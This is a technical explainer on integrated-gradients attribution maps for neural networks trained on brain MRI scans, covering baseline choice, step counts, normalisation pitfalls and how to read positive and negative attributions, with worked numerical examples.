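# Integrated gradients on brain scans: how reliable the maps are, and what is lost when negative values are discarded

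## What an attribution map of a brain scan is meant to show

An attribution map of a brain scan is a three-dimensional image with the same shape as the scan. Each voxel, or cell of the image, holds a number for that voxel's part in a neural network's output. Researchers compute these maps because a network trained on scans can separate patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, or estimate someone's age, but its output includes no explanation. The maps are also called saliency maps, heatmaps or interpretation maps. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, chose "attribution map" because some papers use "saliency map" for any such image and others only for the output of one particular method.

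One method of producing a map, integrated gradients (IG), compares the scan with a reference image, called the baseline, and gives every cell a number. The number is positive if the cell's difference from the baseline raised the network's output and negative if it lowered it. Many published figures show only the positive numbers, or drop the signs and show only the sizes, usually after some smoothing and thresholding.

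### The scans and the prediction tasks

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a still, three-dimensional picture of anatomy made of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. In a T1-weighted scan, white matter appears bright, grey matter darker, and the fluid in and around the brain nearly black, so these scans are well suited to measuring the size and shape of brain structures. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) uses a different setting on the same machine to suppress the signal from fluid, so that damaged patches of white matter stand out as bright spots.

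*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of scan from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. At 1 mm resolution, each volume has 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million. A 224 × 224 photograph, a common input size for image networks, has about 50,000 pixels.

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes with nearby neural activity. It produces a series of coarser volumes over several minutes while the person performs a task or rests.

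Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reviewed 75 studies that tried to explain networks trained on brain images. The most common task was distinguishing patients from healthy people, especially in Alzheimer's disease. Another task is estimating brain age. A network learns to predict calendar age from the scans of healthy people, and researchers then treat a predicted age well above a patient's actual age as a sign of disease. Networks trained on fMRI can decode mental states, for instance whether a person was looking at a face, a body, a place or a tool. Siegel and colleagues trained a network on FLAIR scans to predict lesion load, the total volume of the bright white-matter patches that often accompany stroke and dementia.

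Each map is computed for one output number of the model. For a classifier, that number is the score of one class, and for a task like brain age, it is the predicted age. A positive value in a signed map therefore means that the voxel pushed the output toward Alzheimer's disease in one study and toward an older age in another.

### The gradient, and why its map looks noisy

Most attribution methods start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one voxel's intensity increases. Suppose a brain-age network predicts an age of 64.000 years from a scan, and raising the intensity of one voxel in the hippocampus from 0.50 to 0.51, with all other voxels unchanged, lowers the prediction to 63.998. The gradient at that voxel is −0.002 / 0.01, or −0.2 years per unit of intensity. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all 7.2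 million voxels in a single backward pass. The raw gradient map is these values arranged in the shape of the scan.

The gradient of −0.2 applies only at the voxel's current value in this scan. Raising the voxel by 0.5 may not lower the prediction by 0.1 years, because the network is not linear and the gradient may change as the voxel's value rises.

The gradient changes a great deal over very short distances. Raw gradient maps look like static, with isolated bright points scattered over the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) set out several possible reasons. They favoured the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales for no meaningful reason. Alternatively, the network might really depend on scattered pixels, in which case the speckle describes it correctly, or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. To illustrate the explanation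 they favoured, they altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and followed the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The derivative swung strongly, although the network classified every version of the picture correctly.

Such swings have a mechanical cause. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. The network's output is then made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where they meet. Training rewards correct answers but does not require neighbouring voxels to have similar gradients. Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture. A smoother map is also easier to read but not necessarily more correct.

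Gradients have a separate defect, called saturation. If shrinkage across the brain has already pushed the Alzheimer's score to its maximum, slightly changing a hippocampal voxel barely affects the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the region may have helped determine the score. IG addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the scan.

### Other methods in use

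Seven other methods turn up regularly beside IG in the brain-imaging literature:

- Input × gradient multiplies each voxel's gradient by the voxel's intensity. For a linear model this is exactly the voxel's contribution to the output, but a voxel with intensity zero always scores zero, whatever the network does with it.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. Siegel and colleagues used 20 noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change beyond 50.
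- DeepLift compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the voxels as signed contributions. The choice of reference can change the map substantially, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) notes.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the voxels. The name covers a family of rules, some of which treat positive and negative contributions differently.
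- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back.
- Grad-CAM works on the output of a late layer, where the volume has shrunk to a coarse grid. It adds up that layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients, deletes whatever is negative and enlarges the result to the size of the scan, so its maps are blurry.
- Occlusion covers one block of the scan at a time and records how much the output changes. It needs no gradients. Munroe and colleagues relay an objection peculiar to brains, which is that a blanked patch in a healthy brain can resemble disease.

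Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM thus discard negative values as part of the computation. With IG it is a choice that the researcher makes afterwards.

The methods also measure two different things. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a voxel changed slightly. IG, input × gradient, DeepLift and LRP are meant to divide the output among the voxels. A voxel can have a large share of the output and a small gradient, so some disagreement between maps is expected.

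Siegel and colleagues applied several methods to one brain-age network and compared patients with multiple sclerosis with matched controls. In the LRP maps, the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers of the brain, carried more weight in patients than in controls, but in the SmoothGrad maps they carried less. The difference between shares and sensitivities is not enough to explain this disagreement, because DeepLift, which computes shares as LRP does, agreed with SmoothGrad.

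### Stability, faithfulness and biology

Readers of a published map may assume that repeating the work would produce the same map, that the map shows what the network uses, and that the highlighted regions matter in the disease. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Stability is how similar the maps remain when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed used in training. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model actually uses, whether or not that makes biological sense. Biological validity, a term from a review by Munroe and colleagues, is whether the map captures the real process in the brain. Of the 75 studies in that review, 62 did not evaluate stability, which the review calls robustness. For biological validity, 26 did no check and 31 made only a qualitative one, often by comparing the highlighted regions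 with those in earlier reports. Only 18 compared their maps quantitatively with some outside standard.

A map can be stable without reflecting how the network makes its prediction. A program that traced the edges of the brain would return the same picture for every network, trained or untrained, and the picture would carry no information about any of them. Instability is harder to interpret. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, point out that what a network learns depends on its architecture and its random starting values. Two equally accurate networks may therefore rely on different regions. If their maps differ, the attribution method may be working correctly, and the mistake is to assume that only one set of regions can underlie the prediction.

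A faithful map doesn't have to show biology either. If most of the patients in a dataset were scanned on one machine and most of the controls on another, a network can learn to tell the groups apart by scanner, and a faithful map will highlight the traces the scanners left in the images. Siegel and colleagues describe a less obvious case, the suppressor variable, which improves the prediction only by helping the network interpret another feature. For example, knowing how much the whole brain has shrunk with age helps in judging whether a hippocampus is abnormally small. A network may estimate that shrinkage from regions with no specific link to the disease, and a faithful map will highlight those regions.

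Blank areas on the map also need careful interpretation. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reaches its best performance at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease using only part of the temporal lobe. Other regions may be just as diseased but appear blank because the classifier didn't use them.

*Predicting Cognitive Profiles from Structural MRI using Spatial Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies integrated gradients to regional measurements such as cortical thickness instead of voxels. It describes its results as "model-level contribution scores rather than causal effects".

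### How brain scans differ from photographs

Computer scientists developed nearly all of these methods on photographs. Brain scans differ from photographs in several ways that affect how to read a map. One helpful difference is that researchers usually align every scan to a common template before training, so a given voxel position falls in roughly the same structure in everyone. They can therefore average maps over hundreds of people, which would make little sense for photographs of dogs in different poses. The alignment is only approximate, however. Siegel and colleagues used a linear transformation, which shifts, scales and tilts the whole brain but cannot match individual folds, so they had to warp their atlas of regions to fit each participant before scoring any region.

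Correlation between regions also makes a map harder to judge. Head size, ageing and the scanner affect the whole brain at once, so measurements of one structure carry information about many others. Siegel and colleagues found that only 11% of the voxels whose intensity correlated significantly with the volume of the left hippocampus lay within the hippocampus or a 20 mm margin around it. A network can therefore predict hippocampal volume fairly well from the ventricles, which are larger and easier to see. If the map highlights the ventricles, the map alone is not enough to tell whether the method has failed or has described the network correctly.

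Photographs usually contain an object to check the map against. Anyone can see whether a map for the label "castle" falls on the turrets, and developers can score a map by how much of it lies inside the object's outline. A brain scan has no separate objects of this kind. The signal may be a slight thinning of the cortex across several lobes, or lesions in different places in each patient. Rahman and colleagues add that the brain networks that best explain many disorders need not be confined to one place. Judging such a map takes specialist training, and even specialists often have no known answer to compare it with.

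### From scan to published figure

A brain scan usually becomes a figure in a journal through the following steps, though the later ones vary in order and some papers omit one or more of them.

1. Researchers clean and align the scan. Siegel and colleagues corrected slow drifts in brightness, removed the skull and registered the brain to MNI152, a standard template. They also rescaled the intensities, subtracting 232.55 and dividing by 414.41, so a background voxel of zero becomes about −0.56.
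2. They train a network on most of the participants and set the rest aside for testing.
3. They choose an output and an attribution method, plus a baseline if the method needs one, and compute a map for each test participant.
4. They deal with the signs, by keeping them, by setting negative values to zero or by taking absolute values.
5. They smooth the map, which blends each voxel with its neighbours. The width of the blur is given as FWHM, the full width at half maximum of the smoothing kernel.
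6. They rescale the values so that maps from different people or methods are comparable, and apply a threshold or cap to reduce visual clutter.
7. They average over participants, and sometimes over several trained networks.
8. They lay the result over slices of a template brain, or reduce it to one score per region.

For steps 4 to 6, Siegel and colleagues took absolute values, smoothed with an FWHM of 4 mm, scaled each map to its 99th percentile and applied a cutoff at that value. They scored each region by the 99th percentile of its values. An average would have hidden a small cluster of high values in a large region, and using the maximum would have made a small region's rank depend on a single stray voxel.

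## Computing integrated gradients on a brain volume

An integrated-gradients map requires a trained network, a scan, a baseline image of the same shape and one output number to explain. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to photographs, retinal images, text and molecules. The method does not require any change to the network's layers. The calculation is short, and most of the decisions that alter a brain map concern the baseline and the output.

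### The formula and its properties

The attribution of voxel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where x is the scan, x′ the baseline and F the network's output. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the position on a straight line between the two images. At α = 0 the image is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the scan, and at α = 0.5 every voxel is midway between its two values. The expression in square brackets is the gradient at voxel i, and the integral averages that gradient over all the blended images. The factor in front is the change in the voxel itself.

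Suppose a hippocampal voxel has intensity 0.70 in the baseline and 0.50 in the scan, and its average gradient is −0.2 years per unit of intensity. Its attribution is (0.50 − 0.70) × (−0.2), or +0.04 years of predicted age.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula because it has properties that they thought any attribution method should have. One is sensitivity, which means that if the scan and the baseline differ in a single voxel and the network gives them different outputs, that voxel must receive a non-zero value. Another is implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must produce the same map. For example, engineers sometimes merge a network's normalisation layers into the neighbouring convolutions to make it run faster. The outputs stay the same, so the IG map does too. DeepLift and LRP lack this property because they pass finite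 differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the map can depend on how the computation is divided into layers.

The property that matters most in practice is completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions of all voxels add up to the output on the scan minus the output on the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all voxels, of the gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and integrating that rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change in F. Completeness also implies sensitivity, because if the scan and baseline differ in only one voxel, that voxel's attribution must equal the entire difference in output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness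 also gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

Completeness fixes only the total. Any path from the baseline to the scan satisfies it, but each path divides the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal values to two inputs that play the same role in the network and have the same intensities. Others have since shown that different sets of conditions also single out IG. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs are a good reason to prefer IG to an arbitrary rule, but they can't show that one way of dividing up a prediction is the true one.

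### A saturated network, worked by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem of saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x below 1, the ReLU outputs 1 − x, so F equals x and the gradient is 1. For x above 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so F stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the input is 0, so a raw gradient map shows nothing. Input × gradient is also 0, since it equals 2 × 0.

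Along the path from 0 to 2, x equals 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). A brain scan whose Alzheimer's score has already reached its ceiling is like the input of 2. Integrating along the path recovers the contribution because the path also passes through images on which the score was still rising.

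### The number of steps and the convergence check

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so a map with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computing as a raw gradient map. Too few steps make the attribution inaccurate. In the example above, five steps evaluate the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96, and with 101 steps it is 0.99.

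Because of completeness, the researcher can check the map by comparing its sum with F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two within 5% of each other, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from F(x) − F(x′).

The number of steps varies widely between studies of brain images. In *Brain-PACE*, Maddox, Newman and colleagues (2026) used 30 steps on volumes of 167 × 212 × 160 voxels, after finding in tests that the result had converged by then. They repeated the calculation for five trained networks, which makes 150 passes per map. In *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps, but their network takes two-dimensional slices as input rather than whole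 volumes. In *An analysis-ready and quality controlled resource for pediatric brain white-matter research*, Richie-Halford, Cieslak and colleagues (2022) used 128 steps to explain a network that classifies whether a child's diffusion MRI scan, which records how water moves through the tissue, is good enough to use. None of these numbers can serve as a standard for another project, because the right number depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the path, which varies with the network, the baseline and the scan.

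For example, suppose a brain-age network predicts 71.0 years for a scan and 62.0 for the baseline. The map should add up to the difference, 9.0 years. A sum of 8.7 leaves a gap of 3%, which is acceptable by the 5% standard, while a sum of 7.5 means that more steps are needed. The percentage is misleading when the two outputs are close together. If the scan's predicted age is 62.1, the map should add up to 0.1 years, and an error of only 0.05 years is a gap of 50%, even if single regions contribute several years in opposite directions. In such cases, it makes more sense to compare the gap with the sum of the absolute attributions.

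A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate map. Errors of opposite sign in different voxels can cancel in the sum, so it is worth doubling the number of steps for a few scans and comparing the two maps voxel by voxel. A small gap also doesn't show that the baseline was well chosen, because completeness holds for every baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is meant to represent the absence of whatever the network responds to. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with an output near zero, so that the map divides up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an imperceptible alteration could bring an image's output to zero, and the map might then show traces of that alteration.

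"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline for photographs. Brain scans have no obvious equivalent. A brain-age network will not necessarily output zero years for a black volume, and a brain with no signal is hard to picture. The choice of baseline also affects how the map is read, because it helps determine whether a voxel's value is positive or negative.

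#### All zeros

An all-zero baseline is easy to specify and the same for everyone. It makes most sense when zero has a physical meaning. *An Interpretable Generative Multimodal Neuroimaging-Genomics Framework for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease* (Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a classifier whose structural input is a map of grey matter, where zero means no grey matter. The classifier also takes in genetic data, with random noise as the baseline, and fMRI correlations between brain networks, with zeros as the baseline.

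On an ordinary T1-weighted scan, a baseline of zero is harder to justify. Siegel and colleagues object that zero-intensity voxels are non-brain tissue or scanner artefacts, so zero doesn't represent any meaningful alternative state of the cortex. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) also write in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks.

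A black baseline also gives dark voxels almost no attribution, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. For example, on a scale where black is 0, a voxel at the edge of a ventricle might contain tissue with an intensity of 0.60 in healthy people, but fluid with an intensity of 0.05 in a patient whose ventricle has expanded. Suppose for simplicity that the average gradient of the Alzheimer's score at this voxel is −2 for both baselines, so that darkening the voxel raises the score. With a healthy brain as the baseline, the attribution is (0.05 − 0.60) × (−2) = +1.10. With a black baseline, it is (0.05 − 0) × (−2) = −0.10. If the fluid were perfectly black, the attribution would be zero whatever the gradient. This is a serious drawback, because enlarged ventricles are among the most visible signs of a shrinking brain. Goh and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs,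 where maps with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

#### An average healthy brain

Gryshchuk and colleagues used the mean image of their cognitively normal participants as the baseline. The map then shows which departures from a normal brain raised the score, which a neurologist might want to know. With this baseline, dark voxels can receive large values. A disease classifier should also give the mean healthy image a low score, although this needs checking.

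The average also has problems. It is blurrier than any real brain, so even a healthy person's sharp cortical folds differ from it. Gryshchuk and colleagues aligned their scans only with a linear transformation and did not remove the skull, so differences in head shape can enter the map along with differences in the brain. A voxel that matches the average gets zero, so the map can't show that a normal-sized hippocampus lowered a person's Alzheimer's score. For brain age, the researcher must also choose the average brain's age. Siegel and colleagues call mean-intensity references ad hoc, though they used the population's mean scan as the reference for DeepLift in their own tests.

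#### Blurred images and noise

A baseline made by blurring the scan keeps the person's head size and overall brightness, so the map covers only the detail that blurring removes. The middle of a large ventricle looks the same in the scan and the blurred copy, so it gets no attribution, while the ventricle's edges can get a lot. The width of the blur is another arbitrary setting.

Random noise is another image without a signal, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it as legitimate a baseline as black, though they found that black may show edges more cleanly. Goh and colleagues compared the two on photographs by replacing the regions that a map ranked highest with random values and measuring how far the network's score fell. For one of their networks, the result was 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.51 with a single noise image, where lower is better. Averaging the maps from five noise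 images made them smoother but did not improve the result (21.54). Goh and colleagues also point out that uniform noise is just as unfamiliar to a network as a black image.

#### Several baselines

Averaging over baselines makes more sense when the baselines are real scans, for instance from 20 healthy people. Every path then starts from a real brain, and no single person's anatomy dominates. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the form of completeness for random baselines, in which the attributions add up to the output on the scan minus the mean output on the baselines. Using 20 baselines with 50 steps each takes 1,000 passes per scan. Siegel and colleagues, discussing DeepLift, considered large, representative sets of reference scans computationally infeasible for brain volumes. A smaller set may be enough, and a researcher can test this by adding baselines until the map stops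 changing.

#### The same person's earlier scan

Maddox and colleagues used each person's earlier scan as the baseline instead of a common reference. Brain-PACE takes two scans of one person and predicts the time between them, so a prediction longer than the true interval suggests fast ageing. The network has two identical branches, one for each scan, and subtracts the features of one from those of the other. To compute a map, they kept the earlier scan fixed in its branch and changed the other branch's input step by step from the earlier scan to the later one. Any voxel with the same intensity in both scans gets a value of zero, so the map largely excludes the person's permanent anatomy.

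Maddox and colleagues write that this precisely isolates the structural changes behind the prediction, which seems too strong a claim for real scans. Noise, slight misalignment or a new scanner will also change intensities, and the map will include those changes wherever the network responds to them. The path also starts from two identical scans, whereas the scans in each training pair were taken at least half a year apart.

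Another weakness of all baselines made from brains is that the formula blends intensities. The image halfway between a healthy brain and a shrunken one therefore shows both brains overlaid, with grey voxels where the border of the ventricle has moved, rather than a brain that has shrunk half as much.

The choice of baseline for brain scans therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. For a disease classifier on T1-weighted scans, a healthy-brain baseline is easier to defend than a black one, mainly because of the ventricles. Computing the map with two baselines is an easy way to check how much the result depends on the choice. Siegel and colleagues prefer to avoid the choice by using SmoothGrad, which needs no baseline and did best in their tests, but SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to each voxel and does not divide the output among the voxels.

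### Correcting for an arbitrary baseline

Tachikawa, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients to Reliably Interpret EEG Classification*, kept the zero baseline and tried to correct for its effects afterwards. They worked with EEG, which records electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Their reference was Shapley sampling, which switches inputs on one after another in random order, records how much each one changes the output and averages over many orders. Because this is extremely slow, they ran it on only ten recordings, then added the difference between its values and those of IG to the IG values of all the other recordings.

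On a network that distinguished people with alcoholism from controls and processed each electrode separately, the rank correlation with full Shapley sampling rose from 0.26 for plain IG to 0.99 for the corrected version. On a network that mixed the electrodes, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.79. The correction took about 16 times as much computing as plain IG, and full Shapley sampling took about 300 times as much.

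These results are hard to apply to MRI. The proof behind the correction assumes that the network processes every input independently and in the same way, but a three-dimensional convolution mixes neighbouring voxels. Switching on the voxels of a full-resolution volume one at a time, in a single random order, would also take about 7.2 million passes through the network, unless the researcher switched on whole regions at once.

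Agreement with Shapley sampling does not prove that an attribution is correct either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. IG assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because that input determines the output all along the path. The Shapley approach assigns half to each input. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

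### Zero is not black after normalisation

After the intensities are rescaled, a step often called z-scoring, an array of zeros no longer represents a black image. With the UK Biobank constants that Siegel and colleagues used (232.55 and 414.41), it represents a volume in which every voxel, inside and outside the head, has an original intensity of 232.55. A black voxel has a rescaled value of −0.56.

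The mistake is easy to make because Captum, the software library that Maddox et al. and Gryshchuk et al. both used, uses a baseline of zeros if the user doesn't supply one. The table shows the effect on the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, using the real values of the two constants and illustrative tissue intensities.

| Voxel | Raw intensity | Normalised value | Difference from an array of zeros | Difference from true black |
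| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Fluid | 150 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.36 |
| Grey matter | 800 | +1.37 | +1.37 | +1.93 |
| White matter | 1,100 | +2.09 | +2.09 | +2.65 |

With an array of zeros as the baseline, background voxels, which contain no tissue, can receive attributions. The factor for fluid is negative instead of positive, so the same average gradient gives an attribution of the opposite sign. The voxels that always get zero are now those with an intensity near 232.55, which in this example lies between fluid and grey matter. The completeness check will not detect any of these changes.

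Normalisation does no harm if the researcher applies it to the baseline as well. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance, which means that shifting and rescaling the input and the baseline together leaves the attributions unchanged, provided that the model compensates for the change. The safe procedure is to build the baseline in raw intensities and preprocess it in the same way as the scans.

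The same confusion affects Siegel and colleagues' objection to zero baselines. They criticise input × gradient because zero-intensity voxels are not brain tissue, but if they multiplied the gradient by their normalised values, the implied baseline was a uniform dark grey, not black. A grey baseline is no more natural than a black one, but it favours different voxels.

### When the method reduces to input × gradient

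For some networks, IG with a zero baseline gives exactly the same map as input × gradient, which needs a single backward pass. Consider a network made only of ReLUs and of layers that multiply by weights, without biases, the constants that a layer normally adds to its result. Multiplying the input of such a layer by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. The same is true of a ReLU, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. It is therefore true of the whole network:

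F(αx) = αF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α times the gradient at αx on the left and α times the gradient at x on the right. Dividing by α shows that the two gradients are equal. With a zero baseline, the images along the path are exactly the images αx, so the gradient is the same at every step and its average is the gradient at the scan:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

Dimming the whole image never switches a ReLU on or off, so the path has no flat stretches and the additional steps do not improve the result.

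The methods disagree in the saturation example because that network has biases, its two 1s. Most brain-imaging networks have them too. Batch normalisation, which Brain-PACE uses in every convolutional block, acts as a bias because it adds a constant to each channel. A sigmoid at the output also breaks the equality. The two maps are easy to compare for a given network, and if they are nearly identical, the method that needs less computation is enough. The zero baseline in this result is zero in the array that enters the network, so for z-scored scans it is the grey baseline, not the black one.

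### Which output to explain

A classifier usually computes one unbounded score per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax or sigmoid function. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the probability, but Tachikawa and colleagues say the usual practice is to take gradients before the softmax.

The two choices can produce different maps. With two classes, the probability of Alzheimer's disease depends only on the difference between the Alzheimer's logit and the healthy logit. A voxel that raises both by the same amount has no effect on the probability, but it gets a positive value in a map of the Alzheimer's logit. It gets a value of zero in a map of the difference between the logits.

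The probability has a disadvantage too, because it flattens out near 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to the difference in logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Between a healthy baseline and a clear case of the disease, most of the change in probability may happen over a short stretch of the path. The map then mainly reflects the gradients of the few blended images in that stretch, and a sum with too few steps can miss them. The probability also hides differences between confident predictions. Logit differences of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, so the two maps have nearly the same total.

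Richie-Halford and colleagues explained a single sigmoid output, the probability that a scan passes quality control. Positive values in their maps are evidence for passing, and negative values are evidence for failing. Gryshchuk and colleagues made the final diagnosis by majority vote over 120 slices. A vote has no useful gradient, so IG can explain the slice scores but not the final diagnosis.

Regression is simpler, since the attributions have the same unit as the prediction, such as years. They sum to the difference between the predictions for the scan and the baseline. If the researchers standardised the target before training, they have to multiply the map by the target's standard deviation to restore the original unit. But Brain-PACE outputs probabilities for 80 possible intervals, so researchers have to combine these into one number, such as the expected interval, before they can compute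 a gradient.

Because IG is linear, averaging the IG maps of several networks that share a baseline gives exactly the IG map of their averaged output. This justifies averaging the maps over an ensemble whose prediction is the average of its networks' outputs.

### Noise along the path

IG maps often remain speckled even though the method averages the gradient over a path. Goh and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, which means that the deeper a network is, the more its gradient resembles white noise as the input changes. The path is a single line through a space with millions of dimensions, and many of the images on it look unlike any scan in the training data. Using more steps brings the sum closer to the true integral but does not remove noise in the integral itself.

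One fix is to average the IG maps of several noisy copies of the scan, as SmoothGrad does with gradient maps. Twenty copies with 50 steps each take 1,000 passes. With a fixed baseline, the averaged map's values add up to the average output on the noisy copies minus the output on the baseline, so a version of completeness still holds.

Goh and colleagues proposed a different repair, SmoothTaylor, which replaces the path with 100 to 200 noisy copies z of the image x. It multiplies the gradient at each copy by xᵢ − zᵢ and averages the products. In tests on 1,000 photographs and two networks, its maps were smoother than those of IG and better at finding the regions that mattered to the score, especially when the method adapted the amount of noise to each image. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothTaylor is neither the least noisy nor the most sensitive method.

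SmoothTaylor is poorly suited to dividing up a prediction, because its attributions add up to roughly zero and not to a predicted age or a disease score. This follows from its derivation, which assumes that the network gives the noisy copies nearly the same output as the original. The settings for photographs also may not suit brain scans. Goh and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 on normalised images. With the UK Biobank constants, a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to about 207 units of raw intensity, a large part of the contrast between grey and white matter in the table above.

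A curved path can also avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. Completeness still holds, as it does for every path, but voxels with equal roles are no longer guaranteed equal attributions. In a brain map, matching voxels in the left and right hemispheres could then get different values, even if the network uses both in the same way.

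## What positive and negative values mean

IG multiplies a voxel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient. Either factor can be negative, so the sign of a voxel in the map depends on the scan and the baseline as well as on the network. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the two factors Delta and Cumulated Gradients.

### Negative gradients and negative attributions

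A negative gradient means that brightening the voxel slightly would lower the output, whereas a negative IG value means that the voxel's difference from the baseline lowered the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the gradient a local attribution and the IG value a global one.

| Voxel compared with the baseline | Average gradient | Attribution | What happened |
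| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brighter | Positive | Positive | Brightness raises the output, and the voxel is brighter |
| Brighter | Negative | Negative | Brightness lowers the output, and the voxel is brighter |
| Darker | Positive | Negative | Brightness raises the output, but the voxel is darker |
| Darker | Negative | Positive | Brightness lowers the output, but the voxel is darker |

When a voxel is darker than the baseline, its attribution and average gradient have opposite signs. Such voxels are common in T1-weighted scans of shrinking brains, because dark fluid replaces lost tissue. With a healthy brain as the baseline, a shrunken hippocampus typically belongs in the last row, with a negative gradient and a positive attribution.

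The sign of a voxel's gradient is easy to confuse with the sign of its contribution to the prediction. In *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025) computed gradient maps for networks that outline blood vessels in liver and brain scans. They write that a negative gradient means that the voxel decreases the output and so pushes the prediction toward "background". But a dark voxel beside a bright vessel can have a negative gradient because brightening it would make the vessel harder to tell from its surroundings. Its darkness therefore favours the label "vessel". The mistake does not affect their main result, which concerns location. In the brain scans, the median distance between a cluster of strong gradients and the point whose prediction was being explained was only 0.20 voxels.

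### A worked example with four voxels

If a disease score is a weighted sum of four voxel intensities plus a constant, its gradient equals the weights everywhere, so IG needs no averaging. Each voxel's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule for linear models and contrasts it with sensitivity analysis, which uses only the weights and therefore produces the same map for every patient.

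| Voxel | Weight | Patient | Average healthy brain | Attribution against the healthy brain | Attribution against black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampus | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Edge of a ventricle | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Preserved cortex | −3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| Voxel brighter in patients | +1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Sum | | | | +0.8 | −3.0 |

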